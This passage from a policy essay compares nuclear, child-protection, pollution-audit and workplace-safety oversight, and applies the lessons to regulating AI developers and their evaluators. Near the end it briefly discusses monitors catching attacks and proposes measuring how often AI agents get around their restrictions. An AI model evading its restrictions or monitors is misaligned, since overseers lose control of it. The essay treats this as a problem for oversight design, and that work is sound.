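President Trump ordered a reform of the NRC in May 2025, which may change this balance. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, called for a "deployment-oriented" approach in *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025). Faster licensing would not necessarily make the NRC less willing to close a badly run plant. If it did, INPO would have to rely more on insurance premiums and on embarrassment, which had not been enough at Peach Bottom.

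AI developers resemble nuclear operators in that there are few of them and one company's accident can damage the reputation of all. But they compete much harder than nuclear companies did in the 1980s, when regulation limited competition between electricity suppliers. They also have no common insurer that requires inspections, and no American agency has routine power to shut them down, as the NRC does with reactors. William Reilly, who co-chaired the commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, suggested that oil companies might copy INPO, but he said any such body should supplement strong federal regulation.

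## Child protection social workers in England

English child protection is probably the best-documented case of displacement. Researchers observed social workers for about 240 days and found that many took shortcuts to meet deadlines the government had set to protect children. The researchers showed convincingly how deadlines and forms could lead to mistakes. The evidence on how much time the paperwork took is weaker, and none of the evidence shows how many children were harmed as a result. The government later let eight councils relax the deadlines, but in the one council with published figures, social workers visited families about as often as before.

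### Deadlines, targets and an electronic record

Victoria Climbié, an eight-year-old who lived in the London borough of Haringey, died in February 2000 after months of abuse by her great-aunt and the great-aunt's boyfriend. A public inquiry under Lord Laming, which reported in 2003, heavily criticised how Haringey's social services handled referrals (the reports that bring a child to their attention) and assessed what the child needed. In 2000, the government had introduced a national framework that made the first look at a child a separate stage, called the initial assessment. After the inquiry, the government gave that stage even more importance.

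By 2007 a department had one day to decide what to do about a referral. If it chose an initial assessment, a social worker had seven days to see the child and complete the assessment. More complicated cases went on to a longer "core" assessment with its own deadline. National performance indicators tracked these assessments, and inspectors checked closely whether staff had followed procedure.

The government also required an electronic record, the Integrated Children's System (ICS). According to a review of research on the system by the social worker John Randall, it began in 2004 and was mandatory for every children's service in England and Wales. The software took staff through each step of a case and kept a trail that others could audit. The form for an initial assessment was typically ten pages long, with more than twenty free-text boxes, according to Wastell, White and Broadhurst in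 *The Chiasmus of Design*.

Staff had mixed views of the system from the start. In a University of York study of four pilot authorities, social workers and managers praised its potential, according to Community Care, a magazine for social workers. But Wastell and colleagues point out that pilot studies also recorded complaints about extra work and bureaucracy, which the government seems to have treated as temporary problems.

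Peter Connelly died in Haringey in August 2007, aged 17 months, while these reforms were under way. After the trial over his death ended in November 2008, newspapers reported that the £30 million computer system was keeping social workers away from families. The government ordered an inquiry and set up a task force to review frontline social work, including the design of the ICS. Sue White, one of the researchers studying the system, joined the task force.

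### How social workers met the deadlines

White and her colleagues began fieldwork in 2007 with 15 teams that carried out initial assessments for four English authorities and one Welsh one. The researchers watched the teams' daily work, read case files, and held 60 interviews and 10 focus groups.

The average department in England received 306 referrals a month in 2006–07, or about 15 every working day. The researchers found that all but one of the authorities they studied received far more referrals than staff could manage. One team leader, who might have 50 new contacts to clear from her inbox by the end of the day, told them that "we are looking to close cases not open them".

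Staff therefore relied on rules of thumb. They routinely treated anonymous referrals as malicious and were often suspicious of reports from neighbours and relatives. The researchers heard that teams routinely took no further action on children over 13, reasoning that they must have lived with their problems for a long time and become resilient. One authority answered the first two reports of domestic violence in a family with a letter to the parents, and visited only after the third. A manager in a later trial explained that such a letter could easily reach the victim's partner, who may be opening her post.

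Workers also took shortcuts with the form. One manager said a visit was unnecessary if a teacher had seen the child, because the question on the form was whether anyone had seen the child, not whether the social worker had. The social worker saw no point in an assessment without seeing the children. In every authority, staff had started to fill in the beginning and end of the form and skip the middle, which was about the child. Some wrote one general account to fit all the children in a family. In the busiest teams, students wrote up cases they knew nothing about. The software locked entries after 24 hours, so staff needed special permission to correct a mistake.

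Some workarounds probably made children safer. A few teams met the target by recording an assessment as complete, but kept the case open while they gathered more information. An official who saw only the performance figures could not have distinguished these teams from ones that had finished, and would have marked down a team that took the same care but honestly reported missing the deadline. A regulator that set AI developers a fixed time for closing safety incidents could have the same difficulty.

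The researchers came closest to finding evidence of harm in the files of open cases. They commonly found that a child had been through several initial assessments, each more serious than the last, before the department took the case on. This suggests that staff had closed some cases too early. But children whose problems ended after one assessment would not appear among the open cases, so the files cannot show how often a quick closure was a mistake.

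Some of these habits existed before the ICS. Laming had found that social services in Ealing and Brent, two other boroughs involved in Victoria's case, assumed that anonymous callers were malicious. A family friend who asked to remain anonymous had referred Victoria twice. The later deadlines may have made this habit harder to break.

Wastell and colleagues call the tone of their paper deliberately polemical and state outright that the ICS increased the potential for error. *Performing 'initial assessment'* (2010), the journal article from the same research, argues more cautiously that attempts to increase safety "may have had the contrary effect". The cautious version fits the evidence better because the researchers saw many opportunities for error but had no comparable observations from before the reforms.

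### The claim that social workers spent 80% of their time at a computer

The most quoted figure in this debate comes from the same researchers, who wrote in Community Care that social workers, particularly those in teams handling new cases, "reported spending on average 80% of their time at the computer". White also gave a range of 60% to 80%. These are the workers' own estimates, and people may overestimate the time they spend on tasks they resent. Teams that handle new cases also have more forms to complete than those that support families for years.

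Even an accurate figure would not show how much time the ICS took from other work unless there was also a figure from before it was introduced. In a 37-hour week, 80% is 29.6 hours. If social workers had previously spent 60% of their time (22.2 hours) at a desk writing and reading records, the ICS would have added 7.4 hours a week. If they had previously spent 75%, it would have added less than two. Some computer time is also useful, such as reading a family's history before a visit.

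*How social workers spend their time* compared the periods before and after the ICS, but it reanalysed existing data, which were also self-reported by social workers. In focus groups described in Children & Young People Now's *Social workers' time is wasted on complex and repetitive IT system*, social workers said they worked as many extra hours as similar groups had in 2001–02, before the ICS existed. They partly blamed late working on the system's poor design, saying it was repetitive and sometimes logged them out and lost their work. If the ICS added work while total hours stayed the same, social workers must have spent less time on something else, possibly on seeing families. But the hours would also have stayed the same if the ICS had replaced an equal amount of older paperwork.

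### Munro's explanation

In June 2010 the education secretary, Michael Gove, asked Eileen Munro, a professor at the London School of Economics, to review child protection. In her final report, *The Munro Review of Child Protection* (2011), she argued that the system had become preoccupied with "doing things right", meaning following procedures. She wanted it to concentrate on checking whether children were being helped.

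Munro thought the rules had accumulated through understandable reactions. When somebody kills a child, the public is horrified and the government orders an inquiry. The inquiry finds a professional's mistake but does not look deeply enough into why it happened. Because people believe that the right procedure could remove the uncertainty from child protection, the government then adds more rules, and more records to prove that staff have followed them. By Munro's count, official guidance was 55 times longer than in the mid-1970s (UK Human Rights Blog, 2011). The government's response, *A child-centred system* (Department for Education, 2011), gave much the same history of tragedies followed by longer rulebooks.

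Munro recommended ending fixed deadlines for assessments, along with nationally designed forms, indicators tied to assessments, and national requirements for IT systems. She wanted to keep the rules agencies need in order to work together, clear lines of responsibility, and the principle that help should arrive in time. Inspections would continue, but unannounced, so that nobody spent weeks preparing. Inspectors would examine whether children had been helped.

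She also wanted to keep collecting data but warned against treating it as a simple score. A council that removes few children from their families may be very good at making homes safe, or may be failing to recognise danger.

Besides cutting rules, Munro called for better training, regular reviews of cases, and an experienced social worker in each council who still worked with families and could tell senior managers what was going wrong. She warned ministers against picking only some of her proposals, because fewer rules alone would not produce better judgement.

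Munro's review drew on a wide range of evidence, including about 550 survey responses and meetings with 250 children and young people. But it was not independent of the ICS research. White belonged to Munro's expert reference group, and both White and Wastell sat on its subgroup on technology. Munro's agreement with them about the ICS is therefore weaker evidence than if she had reached the same conclusion separately.

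### What happened when councils relaxed the deadlines

In 2011 the government let eight councils combine the two assessments into one. It also let six of them set aside the national deadlines, which by then were ten working days for an initial assessment and 35 for a core one. Seven of the eight had worked closely with Munro's review, so they were probably keener on the change than most councils.

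*The impact of more flexible assessment practices* (Childhood Wellbeing Research Centre, 2012) evaluated the trials for the government. The researchers interviewed 33 social workers and managers, most of whom did not want the old deadlines back. One recalled telling parents, "you can't send your children to football tomorrow evening", because a social worker had to see the children before the deadline. Others said they now had time to build trust with a victim of domestic violence before involving her partner.

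The best figures come from a council that the researchers call C, which counted its visits.

| Council C | Before the trial | During the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Families visited once or twice during the assessment | 56% | 26% |
| Families visited three to five times | 27% | 46% |
| Families visited six to ten times | 8% | 26% |
| Children seen within five working days of referral | 74% | 40% |

Social workers made many more visits during assessments, but the total number while a case was open stayed about the same. Some visits they would once have made after the assessment now counted as part of it. They may still have got to know families earlier or stayed longer at each visit, but nobody measured how long visits lasted.

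Many children also waited longer to be seen, although council C still saw those at suspected risk of significant harm within 24 hours. The council had set its own limit of 45 working days for an assessment, but 40% took longer. Its deadlines had made social workers visit promptly as well as rush.

Elsewhere, cases that needed no further action stayed open because writing them up was never urgent, which left families waiting to hear the outcome. One manager said an open case was "a good defence why you shouldn't be allocated more work". Another council found that its slowest cases were due more to gaps in workers' training than to the complexity of families' problems. Some social workers asked for electronic reminders of deadlines to be brought back.

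Shortening the forms had a less obvious effect on social workers' time than supporters had hoped. Some social workers said the shorter form gave them more time for families, but others used the longer assessment period to collect more information, which they then had to analyse and write up.

The Childhood Wellbeing Research Centre judged 13 of 22 assessments to be good, but had no time to rate any from before the trial for comparison. It also had too little data on how social workers divided their hours, and it did not measure whether children were safer. The trials show that looser deadlines changed the timing of the work, but not that they gave families more of social workers' time.

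Most of the councils kept an upper limit on the time allowed for assessments. In Islington, where managers had feared that cases would drift, social workers had to visit within 10 days and a manager reviewed progress at 45 days, according to Community Care. National guidance stopped requiring separate initial and core assessments on 5 April 2013, according to the Department for Education's *The impact of more flexible assessment practices* (2014), but kept an overall limit of 45 working days.

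### Records and staff shortages

Defenders of record-keeping can point out that departments struggle to keep experienced staff, so a new social worker may know nothing about a family except what the last one wrote down. One manager in the field study checked each assessment against earlier referrals to see whether its author had noticed repeated concerns, which would have been impossible without records. The researchers also needed the files to discover that some children had gone through one assessment after another.

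This is a good argument for keeping records, but not for the form social workers had to use. The researchers found it very hard to get a picture of a child from fragments scattered across the form's boxes. They did not want to abolish electronic records, which most of the staff they studied welcomed in principle. Wastell and colleagues proposed designing a new system around how social workers actually work, and fixing in advance only what must be the same everywhere.

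Heavy workloads are a more serious rival explanation for the shortcuts. Teams with fewer referrals and better resources did not depend on risky shortcuts in the same way, despite the same deadlines. The Social Work Action Network's *Critical observations on the Munro Review of Child Protection* objected that Munro had left frontline staff responsible for an efficient service without giving them more time, colleagues or money.

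The effects of paperwork and understaffing are hard to separate because both reduce the time available for each child. Suppose 10 social workers have 1,400 hours a month between them to complete 140 assessments, or 10 hours for each. If the form takes three of those hours, seven remain for the family and for calls to schools and doctors. Cutting the form to one hour would leave nine. Hiring two more social workers and keeping the old form would also leave nine, since 12 people would have 1,680 hours, or 12 for each assessment. An observer who saw only a rushed visit could not tell which problem had caused it.

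Every authority had to adopt the ICS, so researchers could not compare children in those areas with children in places that never used it. The government could have introduced the system to councils at different times, in random order, and counted how many children came back with worse injuries after a department had closed their case. It could also have chosen the eight councils for the 2011 trials at random from a larger group, and asked social workers in all of them to keep diaries of how they spent their time.

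## Field experiments on inspection, audit and publicity

Choosing workplaces for inspection by lottery can show what inspections achieve, because the workplaces inspectors visit then differ only by chance from those they don't. In Gujarat, researchers used a lottery to show that auditors reported far more honestly when factories no longer chose or paid them, and that the dirtiest factories then polluted less. In the United States, studies of safety inspections assigned by lottery suggest that they reduce injuries, though perhaps only slightly. Researchers have also studied bad publicity and companies' promises to police themselves, but without a lottery.

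### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996 Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. A private auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the state's pollution control board. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The safeguards looked strict on paper because the board recertified audit teams every two years, could strike off those that filed false reports, and barred audit firms from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row.

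Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the board to test a reformed system, randomly assigning about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to it for two years.

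Under the reform, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so it could not choose a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work, whatever the auditor reported. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

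Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-checked some factories that had stayed in the old system. The table shows the share of airborne dust readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. This range is convenient for false readings because they show compliance without being suspiciously low.

| Dust readings just below the limit | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 73% | 39% |
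| According to the re-check | 19% | 14% |

Ordinary auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the dust limit, but the re-checks showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut that share to about 5%.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was markedly less likely to report compliance at a factory under the reformed system than at one that paid it directly, so a tendency for more honest auditors to volunteer for the reformed system does not explain the result. The auditors' honesty evidently depended on who employed them and whether anyone would check their work.

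### Whether honest audits reduced pollution

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reform, mostly because waste water was cleaner. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When the researchers limited the influence of the highest readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

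The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest factories had cut their pollution, though not necessarily to the legal limit, and the rest had barely changed. The board's penalties help explain this. The board threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where they were likely to lead to serious punishment.

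The researchers tentatively put the reform's costs at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300. The cost estimate includes only part of what factories spent on cutting pollution, and the researchers' value for the harm avoided may not apply to Gujarat. They also observed the reform for only two years, and auditors might eventually have learned to collude with the people re-checking their work.

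Every factory under the reform received the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. There is suggestive evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect. Reported pollution at these factories had been falling season by season, then jumped just as the bonus began, with no similar jump in the comparison group. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so another change at the same time could have caused the jump.

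The parts of the reform may also depend on one another. An auditor could accept higher pay and still invent the readings if nobody re-checked them. Re-checks would help less if factories still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still attract business. A government that copied only the cheapest part of the reform might not get a proportionate share of the benefit.

### Safety inspections chosen by lottery

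Inspectors often visit a workplace because somebody has just been hurt there, which makes ordinary comparisons unreliable. Suppose every workplace averages two injuries a year and inspectors visit only those that had five this year. Those workplaces will average two next year even if the inspections have no effect, so each visit will appear to have prevented three injuries. If inspectors instead choose workplaces that are permanently more dangerous, inspections can look less effective than they are. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), a proposal to study the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), warns that even statistically matched comparisons can be highly inaccurate.

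California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs (Levine, 2012, congressional testimony). If both figures cover the same injuries, the average injury cost about 19% less at inspected workplaces (1 − 0.74 ÷ 0.91), so inspections may have prevented serious injuries in particular.

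Harvard's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries With No Detectable Job Loss* (2012) also tested for the economic damage that critics of regulation expect. It found no detectable effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or firm survival. A study of this size could miss small losses, but it is good evidence against large ones. It covered only single-plant firms, so a large company with many sites might respond differently.

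The same three researchers later found a weaker result in a study of a much larger federal lottery. OSHA used the lottery between 2001 and 2010 to choose which of the most dangerous workplaces outside construction to inspect. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the research, covers 13,251 workplaces. Those chosen by the lottery had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, over the year of the inspection and the next three years. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The foundation therefore calls the result highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence. As in California, the researchers found no effect on business.

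The 3% probably understates the effect of an inspection. OSHA inspected only about 80% of the workplaces it had chosen, and it also inspected 24% of the others within the next three years. The inspection rates therefore differed by about 56 percentage points, which suggests an effect of roughly 5% per inspection (3 ÷ 0.56). This correction is crude because the later inspections had less time to take effect. Arnold Ventures reports a more cautious estimate of 4%, or 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection. By that estimate, OSHA spent $4,250 for each injury prevented, since an inspection cost it $3,400 on average. This doesn't include what employers spent on repairs.

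Neither study could measure the benefit of merely expecting an inspection. If employers took more care because they knew they might be chosen in the lottery, injuries would have fallen in both groups, and comparing the groups would not show that improvement.

### Press releases as a deterrent

A study of OSHA's press releases came closer to measuring deterrence. In 2009 the agency began issuing a press release to local media and trade publications whenever it fined a workplace at least $40,000 for safety violations, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020). In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) treated publicity near this threshold as if it were randomly assigned. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. If nearby employers behave differently after the first fine than after the second, the publicity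 is the likely cause. This assumes that officials did not adjust fines to push particular employers over the threshold.

After OSHA issued a press release about serious violations at one workplace, other workplaces complied much better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, put the improvement in compliance at 73%. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections, costing $714,000 at $3,400 each, to achieve as much as one press release. But publicity cannot replace inspectors, because OSHA had nothing to announce until an inspector found a serious violation.

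Johnson's evidence suggests that employers wanted to avoid trouble with their workers, who might organise or demand changes after reading about dangerous conditions. The American Economic Association, which published the study, notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the effect. In a later presentation, Johnson (2022) also raised the simpler possibility that some employers had not known they could face such fines.

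Some American surgeons improved their death rates by avoiding the sickest patients. OSHA's publicity is harder for employers to manipulate, because the agency announced violations that its own inspectors had found.

### When companies keep promises to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants that had committed to regulate themselves. Plants were more likely to keep this commitment when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor legal compliance records were significantly less likely to keep it.

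This study is observational, so something else could explain its results. Plants that volunteered without a threat may already have had better managers, and regulators may have watched certain plants closely for reasons that also affected the plants' behavior. The researchers concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement. Their results fit the history of Responsible Care, which left companies largely to check themselves and did not reduce pollution.

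Companies have also been selective about which violations they disclose. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives or reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. The violations that companies disclose involve reporting requirements more often, and excess emissions less often, than those the agency's inspectors find. If California offered AI developers similar leniency for reporting near misses, it would need some way to tell whether they were reporting the important ones.

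### Applying the Gujarat reform to AI evaluators

The Gujarat experiment is the most directly relevant to AI, because Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators. A levy on developers could finance a common fund, much as listed companies pay for the PCAOB, and a public body could assign the evaluators. It should probably not assign them at random each year, because an evaluator needs months to understand a developer's systems and few organisations can do the work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where an auditor has to learn a client's books. They also caution that their results may not apply outside the reform they studied.

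The benefit would probably be smaller than in Gujarat, where the old system was so corrupt that auditors had a lot of room to become more honest. No one has shown that METR or Apollo falsifies results. AI developers are more likely to limit what an evaluator may examine or publish, and paying the evaluator from a different fund does not remove those limits.

Re-checks are also harder in AI. Two people measuring emissions from the same chimney use the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit, but two teams testing whether a model can hack a bank may get different answers because one is more skilled or has more time. If the second team finds a dangerous ability that the first missed, the first was not necessarily careless. A bonus for matching the re-check could discourage evaluators from trying unusual attacks, which are often the most valuable. Re-checks would work better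 for narrower claims, such as the share of a fixed set of attacks that a monitor catches.

Gujarat's factories also faced a regulator that could cut off their electricity, a far greater threat than SB 53's fines are to a large developer. If AI developers respond as the factories did, more accurate evaluations will change little unless a bad result has serious consequences for the developer.

### Testing inspection and publicity in AI

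Factory inspectors look for hazards that people have understood for decades, such as unguarded machines. Inspectors at AI companies have no comparable list of hazards, and the most important fault may be one nobody has seen before. Inspections could still catch known failures, such as the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests.

Publicity might work well on AI developers if they fear their staff's reactions, as the employers in Johnson's study apparently did. Experienced AI researchers can easily find another job, so a developer with a reputation for recklessness could lose them. However, a regulator's announcement would add little when the whole industry already knows, as it did within days of the Hugging Face break-in. It would be more useful for violations that would otherwise remain private. The regulator would also need clear rules before it could name a developer for breaking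 them.

There are too few AI developers for governments to simply repeat the American lotteries with them. Suppose a regulator randomly chose three of six developers for inspection, and all three later had fewer incidents than any of the others. There are 20 ways to choose three developers from six, so chance would produce this result 5% of the time if inspections had no effect. Even this result, the clearest ranking such a trial could produce, would only just meet the usual threshold for statistical significance.

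The worst harms are too rare to be a useful measure of whether inspections work. If each of the six developers had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance of ten years without one would be about 55% (0.99⁶⁰). If inspections halved the risk, that chance would rise to about 74%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that inspections had worked, even though halving the risk would be a major benefit.

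A trial within one company would be more practical. For example, a developer with 400 internal projects that use agents could let outsiders inspect 200 of them, chosen at random. Researchers would then compare how often agents in each group got around their restrictions. They would have to search both groups' logs equally thoroughly, since staff on inspected projects might notice more incidents. Engineers on inspected projects would probably pass on what they learned to colleagues on other projects, which would make the inspections look less useful than they were.
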